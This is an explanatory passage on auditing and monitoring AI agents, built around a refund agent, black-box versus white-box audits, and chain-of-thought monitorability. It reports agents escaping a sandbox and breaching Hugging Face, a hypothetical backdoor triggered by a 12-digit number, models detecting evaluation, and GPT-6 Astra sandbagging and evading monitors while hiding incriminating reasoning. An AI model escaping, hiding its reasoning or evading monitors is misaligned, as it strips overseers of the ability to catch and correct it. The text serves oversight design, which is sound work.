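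### How the modes affect each other

Closed, audited cases are well suited to calibrating a predictor, except those from before the provider's last model change and those in which staff acted on an alarm. If the model changed on 20 August, about 3,600 of the quarter's complaints came afterwards, which is plenty for calibration.

Audits also measure what a live monitor missed. Suppose the monitor runs for a quarter without anyone acting on its alarms and correctly reports 144 missed deadlines. Reviewers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the other 7,856 complaints and find two more. That suggests the monitor failed to report about 16 missed deadlines and caught roughly 90% of the total. But because the sample contained only two, the number it failed to report could be anywhere from 2 to 57.

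A stored log can test a new monitor in the same way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so the replay is a favourable test, and it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The live result from September is better evidence. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system's first layer reads the model's internal activity, which a company renting a model can't do.

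Interventions make the other modes' evidence harder to interpret. Once the company holds unapproved refunds, the released trace contains no violations of R1, whether the agent attempted nine early refunds in the quarter or 300. A predictor trained on released outputs would predict zero risk. If an update made the agent worse, nobody would notice until the hold failed and the refunds went out. The log therefore has to contain the proposed output, the released output, and the monitor's decision and the reason for it.

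The program that holds actions is well placed to write this log, because every proposed action passes through it. Nian and colleagues include this point in a wider argument that oversight at any single stage is not enough. Before deployment an assessor can inspect code but not behaviour, at runtime a program can act only on what passes through it, and afterwards nobody can recreate evidence that was never captured. The gate they describe blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the refund agent makes five tool calls per conversation, that rate would produce 2,400 needless stops a quarter, so the company would do better to record every call and hold only the payments.

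To measure an intervention's effect, the company needs a baseline without it. A two-week trial won't provide one for R1, because it would include about 125 large refunds and, at the rate the audit found, only one or two of them would be unapproved. The company would also lose the money paid out in those unapproved refunds.

The company can measure the baseline with the hold in place. Until the hold first blocks something in a conversation, the agent has received nothing from the monitor and should behave as it would without one. The company can therefore count the conversations in which the agent proposes an unapproved refund, excluding proposals made after the first block because the agent is by then reacting to it. This method fails if the agent's instructions mention the hold or the agent remembers earlier cases. Reminders change the prompt before the agent acts, so the company should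 leave out the reminder in a random tenth of cases, with the hold still in place, and compare those cases with the rest.

### A shared labeller

Using one labeller for every mode saves money, but its mistakes then affect every mode. Suppose the agent writes "I have passed this on" to 400 of the 8,000 customers who complain but never follows up, and that the labeller counts the message as an answer. The live monitor then marks the deadline as met for all 400. The predictor learns from those labels that such cases are safe, and the quarterly audit confirms the monitor's verdicts because it uses the same labeller.

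People who read a random sample of 300 complaints without seeing the labels should find about 15 of these cases. For R1, the payment ledger serves the same purpose with less work, since another organisation keeps it for its own reasons. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the general question of who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model.

### What outputs alone cannot show

Even with perfect labels, recorded traces can't reveal a flaw that has never been triggered. Imagine two refund agents that have produced identical traces in 40,000 conversations. One has a hidden flaw that makes it attempt to pay any refund immediately if the customer's message contains a particular 12-digit number. No customer has ever typed that number, so every audit, monitor and drift test gives the same result for both agents, yet they will behave differently on the next message that contains it. An auditor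 who tries a million 12-digit numbers at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The confidence limits from an audit don't cover this case either. After 3,000 clean conversations, the auditor could put the violation rate below 0.1% for customers like those in the sample, but not for someone who has learned the number and means to use it.

The verdicts on past refunds are still correct despite the flaw, because they depend on the trace and not on the agent that produced it. The hold also stops the flawed agent, since it checks for an approval regardless of why the agent attempts the payment. The flaw does undermine forecasts and general statements such as "this agent complies with R1", because these concern inputs the agent hasn't received yet.

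### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can give a guarantee about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers can find an input that causes a failure, but they can't show that no such input exists. They also have to choose inputs by rules of thumb, which biases the results, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's outputs on it without fixing the flaw.

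Their other objections concern diagnosis. A black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter removes rude messages before customers see them, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself is polite, which would matter as soon as the filter failed. Asking the model to explain a decision doesn't help much, because the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached that decision. Without knowing the cause of a failure, the developer can do little except train the model on the failures the auditor found, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

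Auditors with white-box access, meaning full access to a model's weights and internal activity, can run several further tests. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the inputs it found. Auditors can also briefly train the model on a few examples to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back.

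Another test checks whether a model's internal activity contains particular information. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of good answers. The same test would suit R3, with customer groups in place of politics.

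"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes a third kind of access, besides black-box and white-box. This "outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. It helps auditors decide where to look and trace a fault to the decision that caused it. In response to the objection that such access would leak trade secrets, the paper proposes that auditors could run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the developer's site, as nuclear inspectors do.

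Their argument is sound for anyone who wants to certify an agent as safe in general, but white-box access doesn't yet provide that guarantee either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has scaled up a thorough analysis to large models. More access makes an auditor more likely to find the 12-digit number, but it doesn't prove that there isn't another one.

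Cen and Alur argue that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. Access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights isn't enough to determine how the deployed model behaves, because each of these can produce many different models. Such access can still reveal problems. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", and an early look at that formula might have led the company to question it. But only the trained model gives evidence about the system that customers use. Querying it also exposes few trade secrets, works the same way after the developer changes the design, and lets auditors test situations that haven't come up yet.

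They go too far in claiming that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, unlike human recruiters, who could put on an act for the auditor. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Records of ordinary conversations avoid this problem better than test queries do.

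The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box access isn't sufficient in every context. For example, it can't reveal a developer's intentions, which courts may need to know. The refund company can use only black-box methods because its provider won't hand over the weights. Those methods are good enough for R1, because the hold stops payments and inspecting the weights wouldn't.

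An outside auditor who signs a report should follow the more modest of Casper and colleagues' two conclusions and state what access the result depended on. For the July-to-September audit, the auditor could write, "Between 9 and 29 of 820 large refunds broke R1. We had the logs and the payment ledger. We sent no test queries and did not inspect the model."

### Reasoning traces

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they act. If the provider shares this reasoning, the company can see more than the outputs, though less than it could with access to the weights. Before step 4 of the refund trace, the reasoning might show that the agent mistook its own request for an approval, or that it decided to pay because the supervisor was slow and the customer was angry. The output is the same $700 refund in both cases, but the first fault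 requires clearer records and the second may require a different model.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without reasoning traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

However, they are becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors can detect misbehaviour less reliably from its reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying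 out sabotage tasks.

The change was quick. In March 2026, OpenAI described it as encouraging that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about how to word its reasoning only 0.3% of the time in long traces, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures from the Astra system card, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

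| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure isn't directly comparable, because models control long traces less well than short ones. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had nothing to examine.

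OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that can sometimes evade monitors might receive fewer flags by misbehaving less or by being caught less often.

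OpenAI expects the decline to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports on two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but together they suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The causes are less clear. This study finds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control over the reasoning, whereas the March study found one form of it reduced control more than tenfold.

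Design choices may also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which repeat some of the model's internal computation, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read the reasoning at all. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

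The refund company can still use reasoning traces, but only to add suspicion. If the reasoning mentions getting around the supervisor, a person should read the conversation. Clean reasoning shouldn't cancel an alarm from the payment records or shorten a review, because it is now weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection so that less depends on any one of them. The refund desk's hold, ledger and hand-checked sample are a modest version of this, and none of them requires the agent to write down its reasoning.
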